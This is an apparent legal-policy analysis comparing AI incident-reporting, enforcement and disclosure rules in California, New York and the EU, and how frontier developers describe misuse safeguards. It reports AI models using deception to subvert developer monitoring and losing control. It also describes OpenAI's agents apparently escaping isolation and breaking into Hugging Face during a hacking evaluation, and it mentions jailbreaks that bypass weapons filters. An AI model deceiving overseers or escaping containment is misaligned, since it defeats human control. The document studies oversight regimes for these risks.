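The first version of New York's RAISE Act named the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services as recipients of incident reports. Under the New York State Senate's text, the division could read the protocol and would have received incident reports within 72 hours, but it had no power to make rules, inspect a developer or impose a penalty. Cooley and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* both describe the division as the Act's overseer, a larger role than the text gave it.

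### Which events count as incidents

The test in SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act was whether an event had increased the risk of critical harm. SB 1047 listed four kinds of event: a model acting on its own without a user's request; the theft, leak or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them; a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorised use to cause or enable a critical harm. The RAISE Act's list was nearly the same but added critical harm itself. If a jailbreak that reliably bypassed a weapons filter spread online, a developer would have had to consider whether a critical control had failed.

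SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act share a different list of four "critical safety incidents". In the California Legislature's text, three of them require harm:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.

The fourth is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

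Suppose intruders copy the weights of an unreleased model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The developer discovers the theft the next morning, and nobody has been hurt. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General, because losing such a model raises the risk of critical harm. The first RAISE Act would have required the same report to the Attorney General and the homeland security division. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the developer need not report the theft until it results in an injury or a death. By then, the copies may have been shared several times, and the police will have lost time they could have used to trace them.

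Both later laws include a finding that governments need timely reporting to monitor emerging dangers. The definition of a reportable incident serves that aim poorly. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that leads to property damage. But that definition only helps decide which employees are protected, and doesn't expand the developer's duty to report.

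The case for the narrower list is reasonable. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine told Cybersecurity Law Report that the first RAISE Act could be read to cover any increase in risk, however small, and that the new wording gives companies "a bit more certainty". Developers find new jailbreaks all the time, and a regulator that received a report on each would struggle to pick out the serious ones. But requiring a *material* increase in risk, as legislators did for deceptive models, would have screened out minor jailbreaks and still covered the theft of a dangerous model.

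The new definition also treats jailbreaks and stolen weights differently. If a customer gets past the weapons filter and poisons five people, who survive, the developer may have nothing to report. The customer hasn't touched the weights, and the model did what its user asked, so it was not out of control in the ordinary sense. The remaining ground for a report is harm from a catastrophic risk, but five injuries are far below the threshold of more than 50 and probably don't amount to that risk materialising. If the attacker had used a stolen copy of the same model, a single injury would have been enough to require a report.

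SB 53 must be construed liberally, which gives some support to a wider reading in which smaller harm from the same weakness counts as a partial realisation of the risk. New York's law has no such instruction.

### Deadlines

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A New York developer therefore can't wait for its investigation to end. Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster predicted in Cybersecurity Law Report that companies would find this difficult because the first days after a failure are usually chaotic.

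Both states also require notice to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that in New York this notice does not replace the 72-hour report.

The 24-hour duty applies only to a "critical safety incident", so it may not cover the most urgent misuse cases. If a developer's monitoring staff notice that a customer has got past the filter and plans to release a nerve agent next week, there is probably no critical safety incident yet, because nobody has been hurt. Neither law then obliges the company to call the police, though most companies surely would.

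Measure 9.3 of the EU Code sets reporting deadlines by type of event. A signatory has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must report a theft of weights even if nobody has used the stolen copy. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

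The table shows how these rules apply to four cases. Its entries for the two earlier American texts are based on the assumption that the event shows an increased risk of critical harm.

| Event | SB 1047 and first RAISE Act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief copies a dangerous model's weights; nobody is hurt | 72 hours | No report | No report | 5 days |
| Thief's copy helps to injure one person seriously | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for the theft, 15 for the injury |
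| Weapons jailbreak spreads online; nobody is hurt | 72 hours | No report | No report | No incident report |
| Customer uses a jailbreak and seriously injures five people | 72 hours | Probably no report | Probably no report | 15 days |

OpenAI's agents' break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. It caused no known injuries, so its classification under SB 53 depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability and not to provoke deception. But agents can escape isolation without deceiving anyone. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the break-in if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, because the agents acted without a user's request and a technical control failed. Under the EU Code, the five-day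 deadline would probably apply to a cyberattack of this kind.

### How much the DFS office can enforce

Law firms describe the DFS office's powers differently. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the amended RAISE Act gives DFS "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the office oversees implementation and enforcement. Davis Polk more cautiously says the office enforces "certain provisions" and the Attorney General enforces others. The bill's sponsors said the office was there to "enforce the law" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

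Davis Polk's description fits the text of S 8828 best. Section 1427 lets the Attorney General sue over the failures that matter for misuse and doesn't mention the DFS office. Under section 1428(5), the office can penalize only registration failures, false registration details and unpaid fees, so acting on a weak filter would be up to the Attorney General.

SB 53 provides that "only" the Attorney General may sue for its penalty. Section 1427 omits that word, which leaves a little room to argue that the Attorney General's power there is not exclusive. But an agency needs a statute to authorise its fines, and the Act authorises the office to fine developers only in section 1428.

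Section 1428(2) requires a disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could also try to include questions about misuse safeguards. A false answer would then risk a daily penalty. A developer would reply that the section's list covers identity, ownership and contact details, and that questions about filters belong elsewhere.

Section 1428(1) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the office has no stated power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous or to revoke one after an incident.

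Davis Wright Tremaine is right that the office's rule-making power is broad. Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act and consider new reporting requirements, including duties to send it frameworks and give it information after an incident. It would be harder to use this power to set a minimum standard for filters, because the Act does not require filters.

Governor Hochul suggested in September that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The same limit may apply here, and New York would probably need another statute to require them.

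DFS's reputation may count for more than its formal powers. Borgia called it one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country. Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn expected a "supervisory mindset" like a banking regulator's, but thought it unclear how the office would handle vague questions such as what counts as a reportable incident. Unlike a bank supervisor, who can examine a bank's records, the office has no express power under the amended Act to inspect a developer or test its filter.

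The office must also decide whether to tell the Attorney General about an incident, because section 1422 requires it to "consider" passing reports on, as appropriate. In California, OES "may" send reports to appropriate state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but doesn't have to send them to the Attorney General. An incident report could therefore stay with an office that can't bring a case, although someone would very likely alert the Attorney General to a serious incident.

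### Whether the label steers the case

None of the five texts sends safety failures to one regulator and security failures to another. OES receives reports of stolen weights and of uncontrolled models through the same channel, as does the DFS office. The AI Office supervises both of the EU Code's lists. No text makes a cybersecurity agency the regular recipient of incident reports.

The American agencies that receive these reports have some background in cybersecurity. OES includes California's Cybersecurity Integration Center, and DFS has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade. When a report concerns a failed weapons filter, their officials may know more about network intrusions than about chemistry.

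The 24-hour notice is an exception to the single channel because the developer chooses an authority that suits the incident. It might notify the FBI about hackers and the local police about a poisoner. How the developer's framework classifies the safeguard does not affect this choice.

Classification matters more to what the regulator learns in advance. Large developers must send OES or the DFS office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of models every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. This includes the risk that an employee will plan an attack with an unreleased model. The risk that a customer will plan one goes in the public transparency report, which the law doesn't require developers to send to either office. So regulators receive confidential information about misuse by staff, but may know no more than the public about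 misuse by customers.

In New York, the choice between safety and security can also affect which other laws apply. The Attorney General enforces the SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable protection of New Yorkers' private information. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*, her office has indicated it will also use the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against hacking. The SHIELD Act might apply to a jailbreak that exposed other customers' conversations, but it would not cover one that produced weapons instructions. It would not cover stolen weights either, unless the thief also took personal data. In each case, the Attorney General's office would decide whether to sue.

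The Code's two lists don't divide authority between regulators in Europe either. Some companies may also have to notify national cybersecurity authorities under the NIS2 directive, the EU's general law on network security. That duty depends on the company's business and the incident, not on which list a filter appears in.

### New York and California in late 2026

The DFS office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, whom Hochul announced in September as deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DFS staff were already working on the Act and that the homeland security division, the first Act's main agency, is still taking part.

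DIGIT opened its portal on 10 November, and large developers have to register by 1 January 2027. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. One available measure is the daily penalty in section 1428. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, DFS also asks in its guidance for internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, though a developer can agree on another schedule with the office.

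A new research centre at Binghamton University is to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. If its reviewers find a way past a weapons filter, they can tell DIGIT about it, even though the developer has no duty to report it. The Act doesn't require developers to give the centre special access, however, so the centre may be able to test only what any subscriber can use.

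Attorney General Letitia James has been preparing separately. In September she invited workers at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, which partly makes up for the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower provisions. On 17 November she announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will lead enforcement of the Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will be part of her Economic Justice Division and work with its internet and technology bureau. Ten days after the announcement, it was still recruiting lawyers, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

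In California, developers have had to report incidents to OES since January 2026, and members of the public can report them too. OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, OES must publish a yearly summary that doesn't name the companies. New York's first summary is due a year later. Until the first summaries are published, the public has no official way to find out whether any developer has reported an incident.

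California's Attorney General can also hear of failures from employees, because SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to that office or to a federal authority. That protection does not cover reports to OES, so an employee who told OES about a weak filter would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The Attorney General does not have to wait for OES and can sue under older laws, as the state did in November over the Hugging Face break-in.

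### The AI Office's first steps

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations did. The AI Office sent requests about security practices that same month. Companies whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Those requests concern the second of the Code's two lists, but if the answers raised doubts about filters, the AI Office could handle the case itself. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives it misleading information or refuses it access.

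The Commission's powers go further than those of the American offices, OES and DIGIT, neither of which has an express power to test a model or order its withdrawal. The Commission could try to get past a weapons filter before anyone was hurt, without having to find that the company had broken a promise.

### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* gives the intended grounds as interstate commerce and the First Amendment, and notes that an executive order doesn't override state law the way an act of Congress can. The order also threatens states' federal funding, including money for broadband, according to Government Technology's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*. In March 2026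 the White House urged Congress to pre-empt state laws, including those that regulate AI development.

The First Amendment argument applies better to SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act than it would have to SB 1047's safeguards duty, because these two laws rely on requiring companies to publish information. A state can usually require businesses to disclose plain facts, but it is less clear that it can require a company to publish its judgment about which capabilities could lead to catastrophe. The duty to report a theft or a death to a government office is probably easier to defend, so a successful challenge might remove the framework requirement and leave the incident reporting duty in place.

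Before New York had passed the amendments, Bradford Newman of Eversheds Sutherland was quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report as saying it was "almost guaranteed" that the federal government would challenge the RAISE Act. In late November 2026, Crowell & Moring still expected the Act to take effect on 1 January. The firm described the New York, California and Illinois laws together as a de facto national standard, and noted that the new majorities in Congress were promising federal AI legislation.

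Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, OES and the DFS office can each accept a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and a developer may then report under that standard instead. New York requires the developer to send the DFS office a copy of each federal report at the same time. SB 53 has no such requirement, so if OES accepted a federal standard, California might not receive the reports unless the federal agency shared them.

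## What developers publish about misuse safeguards under these rules

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published new or revised frameworks since Governor Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI and xAI now place misuse safeguards under the EU Code's heading, "Safety mitigations". Google DeepMind gives misuse its own section, while Anthropic and Meta treat the safeguards as mitigations in general. The legal wording has clearly influenced some of these headings, but whether it has changed the safeguards is much harder to tell.

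### The current frameworks

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic's announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework lists the risks covered as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, AI sabotage and loss of control, and mentions mitigations and the protection of model weights separately. The framework is for complying with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the older Responsible Scaling Policy continues as a voluntary policy.

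OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pair of documents on 28 May. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. The section on safety mitigations is only about 200 words long. It mentions classifiers (programs that sort messages by risk), automated detection and human review as monitoring tools, but not refusal training, customer vetting or staged access. A separate chapter covers security, and its headings on weights, interfaces and insiders closely follow the Code's Appendix 4.

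Keeping two documents affects enforcement because SB 53 binds a developer to its frontier AI framework, not to every policy it publishes. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which remains the company's own policy. If OpenAI broke a promise made only there, it could now argue that the other document is the legally binding one. The state could reply that OpenAI describes the two documents as together setting out its practices. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would apply in either case.

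Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines misuse as threat actors using the capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models" to cause harm, which covers both subscribers who get past a filter and thieves who copy the weights. Its misuse section therefore includes security mitigations, which protect the weights, and deployment mitigations, such as safety training and monitoring. The framework treats security as one way of preventing misuse, whereas the EU Code lists it separately from filters.

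Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* treats safeguards as part of a general process of evaluating and mitigating risk. Its three focus areas are chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Radiological and nuclear weapons are not among them, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both.

| Developer and document | Where misuse safeguards appear | Cyberattacks directed by people | One document for SB 53 and the EU Code? |
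|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Mitigations, separate from protection of weights | Cyber offence covered, with no stated limit to unsupervised attacks | Serves SB 53 and other, unnamed requirements |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Safety mitigations | Covered | Yes, with a fuller version for the EU |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Misuse, divided into security and deployment mitigations | Covered | Not stated in its section on scope |
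| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | General mitigations | Covered | Not applicable, since Meta has not signed |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework (June 2026) | Safety mitigations | Covered | Cites the Code; keeps SB 53's name for the document |

One document can serve both the Code and SB 53 with few additions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) marks which passages derive from each. The November revision, which added SB 53's requirements, has new sections on internal-use risk reports and a changelog. METR doesn't recommend the example as a model of good practice and says it does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

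OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's misuse safeguards don't fully cover an employee who plans an attack with an unreleased model. OpenAI's risk process covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. Google DeepMind requires deployment mitigations against misuse only for external deployment. To stop such an employee, both companies would have to rely mainly on security measures, such as OpenAI's staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. SB 53's item on internal use is worded more broadly than these policies.

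### How xAI's wording changed

xAI has published three versions of its framework in less than a year. The Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) issued in August had two main categories, malicious use and loss of control. In December xAI (2025) renamed it a Frontier AI Framework, stated that it complied with SB 53, and quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Misuse safeguards still appeared under xAI's own heading, "Addressing Risks of Malicious Use". The June 2026 version from xAI (2026) adopts the Code's headings, "Safety mitigations" and "Security mitigations", and footnotes credit the Code for some of its terms. It does not mention SB 53.

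The June version contains less about how well a filter must work. In December, xAI's rule was to deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The December version also named xAI's public benchmarks and listed the steps in making a weapon that its filters targeted, such as getting around controls on laboratory supplies. The June version drops the figure, the benchmark names and the list. xAI now decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" after considering its safeguards and a safety margin.

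This vaguer promise would make a case under SB 53 harder to prove. The June document doesn't explain why the figure was removed. SB 53 requires a published justification for a material change, and xAI may have given one elsewhere.

Other parts of the revision are stronger. In December xAI relied on basic refusals to prevent misuse for cyberattacks, because outside tests had placed its models below the level of a human professional. By June it had added filters, monitoring of live use and tests against jailbreaks. Its security goal now also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers, whereas in December xAI claimed only to stop "a motivated non-state actor".

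### Promises about cyberattacks that people direct

SB 53's main definition probably does not cover a cyberattack that criminals supervise closely, but none of the five companies limits its account of cyber risk in that way. OpenAI's definition of cyber offence, like the Code's, includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors. xAI describes models causing disruption "in concert with human actors". Google DeepMind covers models that assist in preparing or carrying out an attack, and Meta's threat scenarios distinguish skilled from unskilled human attackers.

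The Code requires its signatories to consider such attacks, which could explain the wording at OpenAI and xAI but not at Meta, which hasn't signed. Companies also have a commercial reason to worry about customers who use their models to hack other businesses, whatever SB 53 requires.

It is unclear whether California can enforce these broader promises. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a developer could argue that passages about other risks in the same document are not part of the framework. The state could answer that the developer must comply with the whole document it published as its framework. OpenAI calls its whole document a frontier AI framework, which supports the state's argument, but describes the document's purpose under SB 53 as managing catastrophic risks "as defined under the TFAIA" (the law's official abbreviation), which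 supports the developer's.

The state probably has the better argument where a safeguard serves both purposes. OpenAI cannot easily separate monitoring for supervised attacks from monitoring for unsupervised ones. The answer would be less clear for a safeguard that concerned only human-directed attacks.

### What developers must publish and may withhold

All five texts combine some publication with some secrecy, but they differ on who may read what the public can't.

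| Text | What the public sees | Grounds for withholding details | Who can see the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Redacted protocol and audit report | Public safety, trade secrets, legal confidentiality | Attorney General, on request |
| First RAISE Act | Redacted protocol | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, legal confidentiality | Attorney General and homeland security division, on request |
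| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Framework and transparency reports, with any redactions | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | No automatic access; the developer keeps the material for five years |
| EU Code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken mitigations; sensitive commercial information | AI Office |

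Section 22757.12(f) of California's SB 53 requires a redaction to be "necessary" for one of the listed purposes. The developer must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. Section 1421(5) of New York's amended RAISE Act contains the same rule. Meta similarly commits to explaining redactions in its reports on individual models, unless the explanation would create undue risk.

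Misuse safeguards are hard to disclose under these rules because the same facts can interest both voters and attackers. In December, xAI stated that it relied on basic refusals against cyber misuse. Readers needed that information to judge the company's precautions, but hackers could also learn from it that xAI had not yet built the kind of filter it used for biology and chemistry. Similarly, the list of weapon-making steps showed what the filters covered and, by implication, what they might miss.

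A developer could publish the rate at which testers get past a filter, which is quite informative for the public and of little practical help to an attacker. It could withhold the prompts that worked, the filter's exact settings and the number of blocked requests that closes an account, which are much more useful to an attacker. Meta commits to something close to this. Its reports are to include the results of adversarial robustness tests and the evidence that its mitigations are adequate, which is more than the summaries SB 53 requires.

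The redaction rule applies only when a developer removes something from a document, so developers can avoid it by writing vaguely. A company that writes "we apply appropriate filters" has nothing to redact, so it doesn't have to explain what is missing or keep a redacted passage for five years. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may make this harder from January 2027. OpenAI's short section on safety mitigations could be an early test of that requirement, although its system cards for individual models may supply some of the missing detail.

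The EU Code allows two versions of a developer's framework. Under Measure 10.2, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the public gets a summary, while the AI Office receives the complete framework under an earlier commitment. Outsiders therefore can't check the complete version.

In OpenAI's combined document, the text that binds the company under SB 53 is a summary of the one it owes the AI Office, so European officials may have more specific promises about filters than California's Attorney General can enforce. California could try to obtain the longer version in an investigation, and might use it as evidence of what the summary means. But breaking a promise that appears only in the longer version would probably not breach the Californian framework.

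Developers can also disclose information only to selected experts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons capabilities that would trigger stronger protections, and shared it only with organisations such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In December xAI likewise allowed for sharing unredacted material with vetted testers or government agencies. These recipients can judge the information, but the company usually chooses them, and they may not be free to tell the public that a safeguard is weak.

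### Independent assessments

Most outside assessments compare documents, and few measure compliance. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, matched passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies to the Code's safety and security measures. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not present this as a judgement of legal compliance. A passage about filters shows that a company has described them, but it doesn't show whether they withstand attack.

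The Future of Life Institute used the Code in a similar way in its November 2025 tables on safeguards. The tables also have columns for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but list no frameworks for them. The institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the other five companies' frameworks with the Code's four specified risks. All five frameworks predate the signing of SB 53, so the tables are most useful as a baseline for later versions.

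By July 2026 the five companies had produced fuller documents, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. It rated Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and credited the company with commitments to third-party audits. The criticism about thresholds fits xAI's June revision well. It applies less clearly to OpenAI, whose full framework for the AI Office may contain figures that the public summary omits.

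Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates the law, SB 53, rather than the companies, scoring it on ten principles with a four-level scale starting at 0. Safety received 1, mainly because the law has no ban on deployment. Security received 2 because the law calls for cybersecurity practices without specifying which attackers they must stop or requiring red-teaming. Transparency also received 2, the highest score given to any principle. The total was 11 points.

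These scores measure laws against a framework of verified capabilities and enforceable controls, so a disclosure law was bound to do badly. According to the analysis, SB 1047 would have scored higher on safety, accountability and governance. The analysis marks safety and security separately, but a filter that users can jailbreak could lower either mark, since the criticisms include a lack of deployment limits under one and a lack of red-teaming under the other.

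### Frameworks that came before the laws

These companies were already publishing frameworks, so similar headings don't prove that a law caused them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies. It treats model weight security and deployment mitigations as separate elements, much as the EU Code separates security from safety. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) shows that Google DeepMind already treated misuse as a distinct category in February 2025. Meta linked its earlier framework to the Seoul commitments, according to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*.

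Companies also influenced regulators. Anthropic described the Safety and Security Frameworks required by the Code as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the Code's drafters borrowed from companies, a company that now uses the Code's headings may be using ideas that were partly its own.

The evidence of legal influence is better where a company states it. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, and xAI's footnotes attribute some of its terms to the Code. Google DeepMind's case is less clear. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, the company raised its security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. These attackers are close to the ones the Code requires every signatory to plan for, but Google DeepMind could also have made the change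 because its models had become more valuable to steal.

Comparing documents can't settle whether the safeguards improved. For example, xAI removed the 1-in-20 figure from its framework, but its filter may have improved, worsened or stayed the same. Measuring improvement would require testing the same kinds of jailbreak on models released before and after the rules took effect, and preferably on models from companies outside the rules too. Even then, better filters might result from better techniques or fear of bad publicity rather than the rules.
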